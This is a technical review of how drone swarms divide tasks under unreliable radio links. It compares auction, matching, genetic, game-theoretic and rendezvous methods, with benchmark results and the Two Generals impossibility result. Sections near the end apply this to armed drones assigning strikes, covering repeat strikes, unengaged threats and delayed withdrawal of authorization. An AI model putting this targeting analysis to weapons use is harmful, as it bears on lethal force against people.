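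*A Distributed Version of the Hungarian Method for Multi-Robot Assignment* (Chopra, Notarstefano and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that doesn't require collecting all the data first. Each robot starts with only its own costs and exchanges partial solutions with its neighbours, consisting of its current numbers and a short list of promising pairs. The robots must all choose the same optimal assignment when several exist, and the method ensures that they do.

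In the worst case, the number of rounds grows with the cube of the number of robots, so doubling the team can mean eight times as many rounds. Simulations converged much faster on average. The proof assumes that every robot can reach every other through a chain of links at every moment. Chopra and colleagues note that it is enough if the links that appear over some period together connect the team. This allows for links that come and go, but not for a lasting partition.

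### Breeding plans

In distributed genetic search, each drone keeps a population of complete plans for the whole swarm. It discards the worse plans, combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes and repairs any plan that leaves out or duplicates a task. Drones send each other the routes that have changed. If a receiving drone can rebuild a valid plan from these routes, it may add that plan to its own population. Each drone flies its own route from the best plan it has.

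Because the search is random, two drones can have different best plans. Even if each plan is free of conflicts, drones following different plans can end up at the same site. A good plan therefore has to reach every drone, and a complete plan can be a long message. In one of Lott and Honary's tests, robots sent plans in fragments and adopted a plan only after receiving every fragment. If a plan takes ten fragments and a quarter of all fragments are lost at random, a single transmission arrives complete about 6 percent of the time.

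With perfect links, genetic search finds good plans. For the ten-site problems on which all five multi-task methods settled, the median length of the longest route was 21 steps for genetic search, 22.5 for Hungarian matching, 40 for both ACBBA and HIPC, and 48 for PI. Genetic search also had the lowest median total travel, at 50 steps, just ahead of HIPC at 51.5. Hungarian matching had the highest, at 70, probably because it scores each site by its distance from the robot without accounting for how close the sites are to each other.

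Genetic search needed far more computation: 1.3 seconds on a laptop, against 5 milliseconds for Hungarian matching. At 50 sites it took 16 seconds.

### Choosing by how many others are there

All these methods are designed to give each task to one drone, while coalition games deal with tasks that several drones can share. *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (Jang, Shin and Tsourdos, 2017) introduced GRAPE, in which each drone's score for a task depends on how many others are doing it.

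Suppose three drones can map two flooded districts. The large district is worth 12 points, shared equally among the drones that map it, and the small one is worth 5. If all three map the large district, each scores 4. One drone therefore moves to the small district, where it scores 5, and the two that stay score 6 each. No drone can now gain by moving, so game theorists call this grouping Nash stable.

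Jang and colleagues prove that the drones reach a stable grouping if no drone prefers to share its task with more drones. This condition fails for a job like lifting a heavy load, where a drone that can't do the job alone prefers to have others join it. When it holds, the number of decisions grows at most with the square of the number of drones. If adding a drone also never lowers a group's combined score, the total score is at least half the best possible.

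In GRAPE, a drone switches tasks on its own and then announces its new choice, so the method needs no negotiation or common rounds. But it assumes that every drone can reach every other, directly or through relays. A drone that misses announcements miscounts how many others are at a task. If two groups can't exchange messages, each may send as many drones as a district needs, giving it twice the required number.

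### When the second drone's value depends on the first

CBAA settles each task separately, which doesn't work for target assignment because the value of a second drone on a target depends on the first. In the search for the lost hiker, two drones would each bid 0.30 on area A, but accepting both bids would raise the chance of finding the hiker by only 0.45. One safe solution is to accept a single bid, recalculate the others and repeat, but then each acceptance takes another round of messages.

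Mammadov and colleagues propose a faster method, Distributed Marginal Return (DMR). Each participant lists its bids, which are changes that would improve the agreed plan, with the gain from each. The participants exchange and merge their lists, then accept the bid with the largest gain. They remove any other bid that reassigns the same drone or involves an area that gained or lost a drone in the accepted change. They repeat this with the remaining bids until none are left. Since everyone applies the same rules to the same list, everyone gets the same plan.

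In the hiker search, both drones list area A at 0.30 and area B at 0.20. The participants accept the first drone's bid for A, which rules out its bid for B and the second drone's bid for A. The second drone's bid for B remains, so they accept that too. One round gives a gain of 0.50, the most that two drones can achieve.

The method works because gains from non-conflicting changes add up. The total that DMR tries to minimize, J, is a sum of separate terms, one for each target:

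**J(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ(x)**

Here x is the plan, and φⱼ is the value expected to survive at target j plus the cost of the weapons assigned to it. Moving one weapon affects at most two terms: the target it leaves and the target it joins. If two changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂, involve different weapons and have no target in common, they affect different terms, so

**gain(Δ₁ and Δ₂ together) = gain(Δ₁) + gain(Δ₂)**

The same holds for any number of non-conflicting changes. It would not hold if J included something that links two targets, such as damage to a building between them. DMR also adds at most one weapon to any target per round, so a target that needs four weapons takes at least four rounds.

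In 100 simulated problems with up to 30 targets and 15 participants, DMR had a lower median cost than CBAA and GRAPE after every round tested, up to six. In most settings, DMR needed one round to reach a cost that the others approached only after three to six. On problems small enough to check every possible assignment, it came very close to the best plan within one or two rounds. Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with CBAA is uneven because CBAA can't assign more than one weapon to a target.

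Counting rounds also favours DMR when messages need relays, because a CBAA drone hears only its neighbours in each round, while a DMR participant needs everyone's list of bids. If ten drones form a line and each hears only the drones next to it, a list takes nine relay steps to travel from one end to the other, so one DMR round takes at least that long. The lists can also be long. In the largest simulated problems, 15 participants with 10 weapons each and 30 targets could produce 4,500 bids in the first round.

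A DMR participant starts merging only when it has received the lists of all the others, so one silent drone can stall the whole swarm. Johnson and colleagues rejected this arrangement in 2011. Yet Mammadov and colleagues say they designed DMR for "ad-hoc, intermittent, and chaotic network topologies", and they criticize a rival method for requiring synchronized rounds.

With five drones in direct contact, 20 lists have to arrive in each round. At a loss rate of 25 percent, all 20 are as unlikely to arrive on the first attempt as a central controller's orders to 20 drones. Resending lost lists fixes this but takes time, and it can't retrieve a list from a drone whose radio has failed or that is cut off by a network partition. The design also assumes that participants don't know how many others there are, so it's unclear how they can tell when every list has arrived.

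A time limit would stop the waiting, but drones that had received different lists when time ran out could accept different bids. They would then calculate their next gains from different plans, and the additivity result would no longer apply to the combined bids. The simulations varied the numbers of targets, participants and weapons, but not message loss, so they don't support the claim about intermittent networks.

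### What each method needs

| Method | What the drones exchange | What the method assumes about delivery |
|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | Changed bids and winners, with bid times | Messages may be late or out of order, but silence must mean agreement |
| Event-driven CBBA | Winner tables, only after a change | Every broadcast arrives, in synchronized rounds on a fixed, connected network |
| Event-triggered CBBA with a timer | Bundles and bids, after important changes or when the timer runs out | A later negotiation can make up for a lost message |
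| PI | Claims, significances and routes | Updated significances arrive as routes change |
| HIPC | Positions and planned routes | Positions are recent enough for predictions, and route announcements arrive to correct errors |
| Hungarian matching from shared data | Positions and task status, but no bids | All drones have the same data when they calculate |
| Hungarian matching from partial solutions | Current numbers and promising pairs | Links connect the whole team, at least over a period of time |
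| Distributed genetic search | Changed routes or complete plans | Enough of a plan arrives to rebuild it, and good plans reach everyone |
| GRAPE | Each drone's current choice of task | Messages can reach every drone, though not in step |
| DMR | Lists of proposed changes and their gains | Every participant's list reaches every other participant in every round |

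## What happens when drones hold different information?

If the radio link in the two-drone example fails, both drones fly to site 1. Drone A scores sites 1 and 2 at 10 and 9, and drone B scores them at 9 and 1, so each bids on site 1, receives no rival bid and keeps the site. Site 1 becomes a duplicate assignment and site 2 an orphaned task. Neither drone can detect the problem from its own winner table, because the table looks the same whether no other drone has bid on the site or no other drone is in range.

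If one of the two messages is lost, the drones still choose different sites as long as the winning bid reaches the losing drone. If A's bid of 10 reaches B but B's bid of 9 never reaches A, B withdraws and takes site 2, as it would with a perfect link. If only B's bid gets through, A stays because its own bid is higher, B never receives A's higher bid, and both go to site 1.

Longer bundles change the error. If each drone had room for two tasks, each would plan to visit both sites when the link failed. Neither site would be missed, but both drones would visit each one.

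### Claims that outlive their owners

A task can also be orphaned when a table lists an owner that no longer has it. In CBBA, this happens when a drone releases a task but the message doesn't get through. A drone that crashes leaves the same kind of outdated entry because it never sends a release.

Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, calls claims left by destroyed drones "ghost claims" and makes all claims expire. Each claim records when its owner last renewed it, and its strength decays from that time with half-life h. After about seven half-lives, the other drones ignore it. Drones copy the renewal time along with the claim, but only the owner can change it, so a crashed drone's claim disappears from every table on schedule, however many messages are lost.

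Horaira tested this in simulations where 34 drones had to fill the 34 positions of a picture. The harshest setting combined 50 percent message loss with a very short radio range, noisy motion and a partial view of the picture. In that setting, a method similar to CBBA, in which drones' claims to positions never expired, succeeded in 5 percent of runs. A version with expiring claims, which also let drones bid again for better positions, succeeded in 89 percent with hand-set parameters and 99 percent after tuning.

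Expiry can lead to duplicated work because other drones can't tell whether a silent drone has crashed or only lost contact. If all of a working drone's messages fail for longer than h, a competitor can take over its task while the first drone is still doing it. A shorter half-life therefore produces more duplicates, though it also reduces how long tasks stay orphaned. MURDOCH's time-limited contracts avoid the duplicate by making the first robot quit when its contract runs out, but then a robot with a broken radio abandons work that was going well.

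One-way delivery causes trouble of its own. When two of Horaira's drones claim the same position, a fixed rule picks one loser, provided both drones compare the same two claims. If only one message arrives, they may compare different versions, and then both can keep the position or both can give it up. The next successful two-way exchange repairs this. If each message is lost with probability q, the chance of such an exchange within n rounds is at least

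**1 − (1 − (1 − q)²)ⁿ**

With half of all messages lost, that is 25 percent for one round and 94 percent for ten.

### Work wrongly marked as done or not done

When a completion report goes missing, another drone may fly to a finished task. In the model used in *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints* (2026), a robot detects that the task is finished only when it arrives. Liu and Zhang describe drones that keep holding or pursuing a finished task because their information is out of date. In their method, drones prevent this by merging their lists of completed tasks whenever they meet. The lists only grow, so each completion record eventually reaches every drone in a group that stays in contact.

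Drones can also make the opposite error and list a task as complete when it isn't. In Lott and Honary's benchmark, a robot crosses a target off when it receives a report that a teammate is at the target's position. That works in a simulation where arriving completes the visit, but a real survey drone can reach a site and bring back a blurred photograph. The error is worse when drones can add entries to the list but not remove them. One mistaken entry would spread to every drone, and Liu and Zhang's rules include no way to withdraw it.

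### Groups that meet again

Two groups of drones that lose contact with each other often choose the same attractive task. When they reconnect, they have to decide which drone keeps it. The robots in *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype* (2026) give the task to whichever robot has the higher score.

Liu and Zhang point out that comparing current bids ignores the distance each drone has already flown for the task. A drone that has nearly reached a site can lose it to one that is ten metres closer, turn away, and then arrive too late at its next choice. If their groups separate and meet again, the bids will have changed and the task may move back. Liu and Zhang call an endless sequence of such transfers a "reassignment livelock".

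Two simple rules can limit task switching. The prototype's robots reassign a task only if the new robot improves the score by at least a set percentage, so small differences don't cause a switch. Liu and Zhang's drones lock a task once they are working on it or within a set distance of it, such as 50 metres. Liu and Zhang prove that transfers eventually stop under their rules. They don't guarantee that the whole swarm will agree before the deadlines, and they state that no algorithm can if the network stays partitioned.

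### The Two Generals problem

Sending more messages may not solve the problem. Suppose the drones have a default plan, A to site 1 and B to site 2, which scores 11 points. A then works out that swapping sites would score 18. The swap helps only if both drones make it, because if only one does, both end up at the same site, leaving the other empty.

Drone A proposes the swap to drone B by radio. A can't safely change course until it knows that B received the proposal, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B can't safely change course until it knows that A received the acknowledgement, because A will stay with the default if it didn't. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and every further message has the same problem.

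This is the Two Generals problem, named after a version in which two generals must attack together or not at all and can communicate only through messengers who may never arrive. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) traces it to Jim Gray in 1978, and to an earlier paper that used a different name. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no protocol solves it.

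1. Suppose that some protocol guarantees a joint swap after a certain number of delivered messages.
2. The sender of the last message swaps without knowing whether that message arrived.
3. Neither drone may swap alone, so the receiver must swap even if the last message never arrives.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the protocol works with one message fewer.
5. Repeating the argument removes every message, which leaves B swapping without ever having heard of the proposal. That is impossible, so no such protocol exists.

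Halpern and Moses explain the result through *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A drone "knows" a fact here if the fact follows from the information it has. A guaranteed joint swap would require common knowledge of the swap, but each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge. No finite exchange of messages is therefore enough over a link that may lose them, even if they all arrive.

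### What remains possible

The result rules out a guarantee that the drones will always change plans together, but many allocation problems don't need one. In the auction between A and B, one message from A is enough, and A needs no acknowledgement because it goes to site 1 whether or not B receives the message. Halpern and Moses also show that weaker kinds of agreement are often attainable, such as everyone acting eventually or within a limited time. A survey can usually wait until the drones' tables match.

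Drones can also make disagreement unlikely. Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum (2026), in *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast*, report the exact limit for two parties that must each choose yes or no after r rounds of messages. If a message arrives with probability p and fails with probability q = 1 − p, the lowest achievable probability of disagreement is

**(the smaller of p² + q² and q)ʳ**

When at least half of the messages arrive, q is the smaller number, and a simple rule achieves the limit. Each drone swaps if its own information favors the swap or if it receives a message that the other drone's does. If only one drone's information favors the swap, the two disagree only when all of that drone's messages are lost. At 25 percent loss, the chance of this falls to about 1 in 1,000 after five rounds and 1 in a million after ten, but it never reaches zero.

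These figures assume that losses are independent. The bursty link described earlier also loses 25 percent of messages, but it stays bad for nearly seven messages at a time, so five messages in a row would fail about 13 percent of the time. A designer who measures only the average loss rate could underestimate the risk of disagreement by a factor of more than 100.

The third possibility is a default that requires no messages. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* gives this as the exception to the Two Generals result, because agreement is certain if the outcome is fixed in advance. *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication* (Bapat, Bora and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea for cases where far fewer than 1 in 100 messages arrive. Every drone has the same list of sites, the number of drones and its own serial number. Each runs the same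 calculation, which divides the sites into groups by number, and starts on its own group.

A drone that finishes its own group of sites checks the next drone's sites, then those of the drone after that, and does any task it finds undone. Every site is visited as long as one drone survives with enough fuel. If a completion report gets through, the drones that receive it can skip the sites it covers. This plan requires many checking flights. It also can't take the drones' locations into account, because they don't know each other's positions.

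### Measuring the damage

In *Performance of the asynchronous consensus based bundle algorithm in lossy network environments*, Rantanen, Modares and colleagues (2018) ran ACBBA on an emulator that reproduced a realistic drone network. Some tasks went to several drones and others to none, especially as the numbers of drones and tasks grew. According to Bapat and colleagues, the results showed that duplicates made ACBBA very inefficient even when communication was nearly perfect. In *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication*, Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues (2020) compared five methods under three models of message loss.

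Lott and Honary extended that comparison in September 2026. Their benchmark covers six methods: CBAA, ACBBA, PI, HIPC, Hungarian matching from shared data and distributed genetic search. Four simulated robots must visit ten known targets on a 19-by-19 grid. The 25 communication conditions consist of one with perfect links and eight levels of severity for each of random loss, bursty loss and fading that worsens with distance. Every method faced the same 500 sets of targets in every condition, so differences in the results don't come from easier layouts.

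Travel increased only moderately. At 40 percent random loss, the average longest route rose from 21.9 to 24.4 steps for genetic search and from 22.1 to 24.9 for Hungarian matching. Across all 24 impaired conditions, the average longest route ranged from 24.5 steps for genetic search to 29.1 for PI. Total travel varied more, from 67 steps for HIPC and genetic search to 106 for PI.

Lott and Honary count a duplicate visit whenever a robot reaches a target that a teammate has already visited. With settings chosen to shorten the longest route, genetic search and HIPC each averaged 1.35 duplicate visits per ten-target mission under impaired communication, and Hungarian matching averaged 1.71. With settings chosen to reduce total travel, genetic search averaged 1.15, HIPC 1.28 and PI 3.41.

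The benchmark provides less information about orphans, the targets that no robot is pursuing. A robot keeps a target on its list until it visits the target or receives a report that a teammate is there, and the mission ends only when the team has visited every target. An orphan therefore appears in the results as a delay. Collision-avoidance messages also always arrive in the benchmark, whereas real radios can lose messages.

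### Agreeing before anyone moves

A separate test shows the failure to agree more directly. The robots stay still and exchange messages for up to 500 rounds. Lott and Honary call an allocation *viable* if every target appears exactly once across the robots' routes, and *stable* if the robots then keep the same plan through further checks. The test excludes CBAA because its robots hold only one task at a time. The table gives the results for 100 sets of ten targets.

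| Method | Perfect links: viable / stable | Half of messages lost: viable / stable |
|---|---|---|
| HIPC | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Hungarian matching from shared data | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ACBBA | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| PI | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| Genetic search | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |

ACBBA and PI often reached a viable plan and then lost it as further bids and claims arrived. Genetic search usually failed earlier, because its robots must receive every fragment of a plan before adopting it. With 25 or 50 targets, genetic search produced no viable allocation even when only a quarter of the messages failed.

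Hungarian matching scored a perfect 100 because every robot started with identical data about the targets and the robots' positions. Each robot computed the same allocation without sending any allocation messages, so the score doesn't show that the method tolerates message loss. HIPC does send messages, but it probably benefited too, because its robots could predict one another's plans from the same accurate positions.

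Drones in a real swarm may hold different data, for instance because one has spotted a target that the others haven't. The moving missions give some idea of the effect. When the robots had to rely on radio reports to know where their teammates were and which targets remained, Hungarian matching produced 1.71 duplicates per mission. Those missions still used a fixed list of targets known to every robot. Lott and Honary's later test added tasks during the mission, but no messages were lost, so neither study shows what happens when only part of the swarm hears about a new task.

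### Planning less far ahead

Poor communication also changes how long a bundle should be. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tested bundle limits from 1 to 12 tasks per robot on 300 sets of ten targets, with perfect links and with 25 percent random loss.

With perfect links, a limit of 12 targets per bundle gave the lowest total travel for ACBBA, PI and HIPC, because robots could plan efficient routes through neighbouring targets. When messages were lost, the best limit for ACBBA and PI fell to 2. Keeping the limit at 12 increased total travel by 14.4 percent for ACBBA and 7.2 percent for PI. It also lengthened the longest route by 30 percent for ACBBA and 42 percent for PI. The same shift to short bundles appeared in smaller tests with five and twenty targets.

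Lott and Honary suggest that long bundles end up with more stale commitments when messages are lost. A robot that plans twelve visits has to tell its teammates about twelve claims, most of them for visits that are still far off. HIPC still did best with long bundles, perhaps because its robots can reconstruct part of the plan without hearing every claim. The experiment didn't measure stale commitments directly, and it tested only one loss rate, with no bursts. The results are still a reason not to assume that settings tuned on a reliable network will suit an unreliable one.

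### When the task is an attack

A duplicate visit in the benchmark adds a few steps of travel, but in target assignment it may mean a second strike on a vehicle that the first drone has already disabled, with a crew that is wounded or trying to surrender. Without a message from the first drone, the second would have to detect with its own sensors that it should no longer attack, and a disabled vehicle can look intact from the air.

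An auction's winner table records bids and winners, sometimes with times, but not the condition of the target. If one drone's camera shows people surrendering, a second drone needs a separate message about that, even if every auction message reaches it.

An orphaned target may be a threat that no drone engages, such as a rocket launcher preparing to fire on a town while each drone's table assigns it to another drone. A false completion can have the same result if a drone reports success when it releases its weapon, before anyone has checked the effect, and the others drop a target that is still active. Repeated reassignment can also leave a threat unengaged as drones keep turning away from it.

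Remedies that suit surveys can be dangerous in attacks. The half-life of a drone's claim to a task determines how soon another drone takes over if the first goes silent. If the half-life is too short, a survey may waste flights, while an attack may strike the same target twice. If it is too long, a survey may be delayed, while an attack may leave a threat unanswered. Locking assignments during the final approach prevents wasteful switching between rescue drones. In an attack, the lock must still allow cancellation, because the final approach may be the last chance to stop the strike.

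A safe default is also harder to define for armed drones. If they must hold fire unless they have recent confirmation, lost messages will cause fewer repeat strikes on the same target but leave more threats unanswered. If they may continue without confirmation, the risks are reversed. The Two Generals result means no acknowledgement scheme can remove this choice, so someone has to make it before the link fails.

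Bapat and colleagues distinguish between the moment when all tasks are done and the moment when at least one drone knows this. Their drones visit one another's sites to check whether the tasks there are done, and do any that are not. If armed drones followed the same rule, each surviving drone would go to every target on the list and attack any that still looked intact.

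## Can a swarm plan its movements so that its members can talk when they must?

Drones lose contact partly because of where they fly, so a swarm can give up some work to communicate better. It can use some drones as relays to stay connected, split up after agreeing where to meet again, or let the drones work apart and compare records whenever they happen to come within range. Relays take drones away from other tasks, and planned meetings add travel and delay. Relying on chance encounters avoids these drawbacks, but the drones may act on outdated information for long periods.

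### Staying connected through relays

A relay is a drone that waits between two others and passes on their messages. In *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning*, Ponda, Huber and colleagues (2010) proposed extending CBBA to deal with its assumption that the network is connected. In a later version, CBBA with Relays, drones bid on relay positions in the same auction as ordinary tasks. *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, 2012) gives the fullest account. It covers teams that send live video to a base, so a task counts only if the drone has a link to the base while doing it.

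The method works as follows.

1. The drones divide the tasks with CBBA.
2. Each drone uses the places and times announced in the auction to predict whether it will have a link to the base during each of its tasks. It counts only drones that will be busy with a task at that moment, because idle drones may still change their plans.
3. If a task would have no link, the drone creates relay tasks to fill the gap, each with a position and a time.
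4. The drones run the auction again with the relay tasks included.
5. If nobody takes a relay task, the drones delete it. The drone that needed it may then have to give up its own task and never bid on it again.
6. The drones repeat these steps until every task in the plan has a link.

Step 5 includes a random choice because two drones may each need the other as a relay. If both gave up their tasks at once, neither task would get done, even though one drone could have relayed for the other. With the random choice, one drone will often give up first and become free to help.

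A simpler planner rejects every task that would break the network. In outdoor flights with three small quadrotors, CBBA with Relays scored more than twice as much as this planner. Plain CBBA scored below zero because the drones used fuel to reach tasks that then failed for lack of a link. Even with relays, one link broke when a drone arrived early, finished its task and left while another still depended on it. Ponda reports a proposed fix that makes drones wait until the planned time.

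Drones within radio range of each other may still be unable to send their data if several videos have to pass through the same relay. In *Multi-UAV Network Control through Dynamic Task Allocation*, Kopeikin, Ponda and colleagues simulated teams of up to ten drones. When the planner considered only range, the lowest average share of time that the network supported the required data rates was 38.6 percent. When the planner also considered data rates, the lowest average was 98.4 percent. In flight tests with a simulated radio network, headwinds made drones late on three occasions, and their transmissions then overlapped with others and overloaded the network.

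### What one relay costs

Suppose three drones survey flooded land around a base. Their radio range is 1 km, and each has time for one task. Three sites within range of the base are worth 6 points each, and a site 2 km away is worth 10. A drone at the far site needs a relay halfway to communicate with the base.

| Plan | Sites surveyed | Points | Contact with the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far site and two near sites, no relay | 3 | 22, or 12 if only live video counts | Lost with one drone |
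| Far site and one near site, with a relay | 2 | 16 | Kept with all three |
| Three near sites | 3 | 18 | Kept with all three |

The relay takes up a third of the team's capacity, so the team surveys one fewer near site, but the base can talk to the far drone throughout its task. If recordings can wait until the drone returns, the team gives up 6 points to be able to redirect or recall it. If only live video counts, the relay adds 4 points to the plan that includes the far site, but the team would score higher by surveying the three near sites instead.

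CBBA with Relays would choose the relay anyway. It values each relay task at the bid on the main task divided by the number of relays, so the relay here is worth 10 points in the auction, against 6 for a near site. These points don't count towards the mission score, so the auction counts the far site's value twice. A relay improves the team's total only if the far site is worth more than 12 points, but the auction will assign one whenever the far site is worth more than 6.

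The cost rises with distance. If r is the radio range, a gap of length d takes

**⌈d/r⌉ − 1 relays**

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A site 5 km from the base would take four relays, so a single survey would occupy five drones.

### Parting and meeting again

Kantaros, Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Temporal Logic Task Planning and Intermittent Connectivity Control of Mobile Robot Networks*, argue that permanent contact is often impossible and that trying to maintain it can keep robots from their tasks, so they plan for intermittent contact. The robots belong to small, overlapping teams, and each team meets repeatedly at one of several possible places. A team exchanges information only when all its members are present. Robots that belong to two teams carry information between them, so the whole swarm never has to gather.

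Suppose drones A, B, C and D form the teams A–B, B–C and C–D, which meet in that order once per round. News that A brings to its meeting with B reaches D in the same round, but news that D brings to its meeting with C doesn't reach B until the next round, and A until the round after that.

In the method by Kantaros and colleagues, the robots fix the order of their meetings first and choose the places later, so they can pick places that shorten their routes. The meetings are meant to recur forever, but this doesn't limit the time between them. The method also doesn't divide tasks among the robots, because each one starts with its own list of tasks.

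RDV-CBBA combines meetings with an auction. Kha, Beynier and colleagues designed it for missions in which new tasks keep arriving (*Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation under Limited Communication Range*, 2026). The drones start together, divide the known tasks with a version of CBBA and add the same meeting point (a rendezvous, hence "RDV") to the end of every route. Each drone comes within half the radio range of that point, so every pair of drones is within range. They then divide any new tasks.

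The simplest meeting point is the depot where the drones started. They can also meet at the average of the positions where their routes end, or at the Fermat-Weber point, which minimizes the total distance they fly to the meeting. The planner can give slower drones more weight when calculating the Fermat-Weber point. If three equally fast drones finish at kilometres 0, 1 and 8 of a straight road, the average is kilometre 3 and the Fermat-Weber point is kilometre 1. Meeting at kilometre 1 reduces the total distance from 10 km to 8 km, but the drone at kilometre 8 has to fly 7 km instead of 5, so the others wait longer for it.

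The best meeting place depends on where the tasks are. When the tasks were clustered in one part of the map, three drones needed a total travel time of 46.1 units if they met at Fermat-Weber points and 55.8 if they returned to the depot. With ten drones and evenly scattered tasks, returning to the depot took slightly less time, 68.3 units compared with 69.8.

Kha and colleagues also tried choosing the meeting point later, from the positions of new tasks. This moved the drones towards the new work and often saved a little travel. But each drone had to work out the meeting point on its own, so a drone that missed the list of new tasks could go to the wrong place. It's safer to agree on the next meeting point while the drones are together, because a drone that misses the list can still find the others and learn about the new tasks from them.

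The main test used this safer version with weighted Fermat-Weber points. Fifty tasks appeared in batches of ten on a square map 40 units wide, and the drones had radio ranges of 1, 3 or 5 units. Kha and colleagues averaged results over 100 random scenarios and compared RDV-CBBA with three methods whose drones resolved conflicts only when they happened to come within range. With ten drones and a range of 5 units, these three methods produced about 70 conflicting assignments per mission, while RDV-CBBA produced none. The three methods' total travel time was also about 85 percent longer. But with unlimited radio range, an ordinary auction outperformed RDV-CBBA by at least 50 percent, because its drones didn't have to travel to meetings.

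The test assumed that a mission centre could always send new tasks to every drone and that every drone reached every meeting. The auction begins only when all the drones have arrived, so a single crash would leave the others waiting. A time limit would let them continue, but they wouldn't know whether the missing drone was still working on its tasks. New tasks also have to wait until the next meeting, and that delay is more acceptable in a survey than in a rescue.

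### Working apart and reconciling on contact

Separated groups can avoid duplicate assignments if only one group may bid on each task. Ponda, Redding and colleagues tested this with three quadrotors and three ground robots in *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints* (2010). When every robot could bid on every task, the team completed 22 tasks. When a control centre offered each new task only to the nearest suitable robot, whose group then auctioned it, the team completed 34 tasks and used 36 percent less fuel. The control centre still needed current information about the robots and a way to reach them.

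Liu and Zhang's method, CC-OPI, works without a control centre. It is a version of PI in which drones replan in flight, for instance when they finish a task or a neighbour comes into range. It adds a locality penalty, a lock on actions under way and a pool for tasks near their deadlines.

The locality penalty discourages drones from crossing the map. When a drone considers a task, it multiplies the cost of adding it to its route by

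**μ = 1 + 10 × (distance from the drone's launch position to the task ÷ length of the map's diagonal)**

A map 10 km square has a diagonal of about 14 km. A task 1.4 km from a drone's launch position counts as twice its normal cost, and a task 7 km away as six times. Each drone therefore tends to stay in its own area even when it can't receive messages from the others. The penalty uses the launch position because an area centred on the drone's current position would move with the drone.

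The lock is the rule mentioned earlier that stops drones from losing a task at the last moment. At the speeds in the simulation, drones cover its 50-metre limit in less than two seconds, so it mostly protects work that has already begun. Adding it cut the messages per completed task from 101 to 52, because the drones stopped reopening settled claims.

A task enters the emergency pool when its deadline is less than 700 seconds away. If no drone appears to have it, the locality penalty no longer applies, and a distant drone with room in its plan can take it. Deadlines in the main test were at most 1,200 seconds after launch, so when Liu and Zhang raised the limit from 700 to 1,500 seconds, every task counted as an emergency from the start, and the completion rate fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

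### How well CC-OPI worked

Liu and Zhang simulated 6 to 16 drones delivering medicine and food on a map 10 km square, with three tasks per drone and a radio range of 250 metres. They ran 30 random instances for each swarm size. With ten drones, pairs of drones made radio contact only about 15 times per mission, typically for about 12 seconds.

CC-OPI completed about 80% of the tasks that a drone could reach before the deadline. PI and CBBA completed 58% to 62% when the drones planned once at launch and never changed their plans. The table gives the results for 10 drones and 30 tasks. Under fixed territories, each task belonged to the suitable drone that launched nearest to it, but a drone that had run out of work could take tasks elsewhere that were near their deadline.

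| Method | Share of reachable tasks completed | Messages per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| CC-OPI | 0.79 | 55 |
| PI, replanning in flight | 0.73 | 72 |
| Fixed territories | 0.72 | 49 |
| CBBA, replanning in flight | 0.71 | 123 |
| PI, frozen at launch | 0.60 | 4 |
| CBBA, frozen at launch | 0.59 | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from replanning in flight. Averaged over all scales, replanning raised PI's completion rate by 12 percentage points, and CC-OPI's additions raised it by another 7. Fixed territories, which involved no bidding, did about as well as PI with replanning. But they led to 77 km of wasted travel, compared with 45 km for CC-OPI, partly because several drones could pursue the same emergency.

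CBBA was unstable when its drones replanned in flight. Tasks changed owners a median of 660 times per mission, compared with 19 for CC-OPI. The counts aren't directly comparable, because a CBBA drone that loses one task also releases later ones, and each release counts as a transfer. Liu and Zhang still take the size of the gap and CBBA's much higher number of messages as signs of instability.

Losing half of all messages increased CC-OPI's wasted travel by about 17 percent but made no measurable difference to its completion rate, partly because the drones had little contact to lose. Even without message loss, only about one drone received a message for every four broadcasts.

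Several assumptions make these results look better than they otherwise would. The drones had synchronized clocks, unlimited battery life and no failures, and they launched from scattered positions. If they had all launched from one base, their areas would have overlapped and the locality penalty would have had much less effect, but Liu and Zhang didn't test this.

The simulation's most favourable assumption is that every drone knew the position, type and deadline of every task from the start, so the drones could have agreed on a complete plan before losing contact. When all the drones could talk at launch, PI completed 84% of the tasks without changing the plan afterwards. That is more than CC-OPI achieved, and it required no contact in flight. Where plans frozen at launch did badly, it was because most drones were already out of range of each other when they made them.

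CC-OPI should be more useful when the situation changes after launch. Liu and Zhang added up to ten tasks during the mission, and the overall completion rate stayed between 0.75 and 0.79. But they announced each new task to every drone at once, so their simulation doesn't show what happens when only one drone discovers a survivor.

These tests don't show whether relays, planned meetings or CC-OPI works best, because each measures success differently. Ponda's score counts tasks done with a live link, Kha and colleagues focus on travel time, and Liu and Zhang count tasks reached before their deadlines.

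### Using meetings to renew or withdraw an authorization

The tests involve surveys and rescues, but armed drones could also use a rendezvous as a checkpoint. They could report what they had seen since the last meeting, such as civilians entering the area, and a commander could then renew, narrow or withdraw their authorization. The commander must either be in contact with the meeting point or send a decision there by drone. A decision sent by drone is only as current as that drone's last contact with the commander.

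The time between meetings determines how long a drone might keep acting on an authorization after the commander withdraws it. If the drones meet every 20 minutes and the commander withdraws the authorization one minute after a meeting, they may not find out for 19 minutes. The delay also depends on where in the chain of meetings the commander passes on the withdrawal. In the four-drone example, a withdrawal passed to A reaches D in the same round, but one passed to D reaches A only in the third round.

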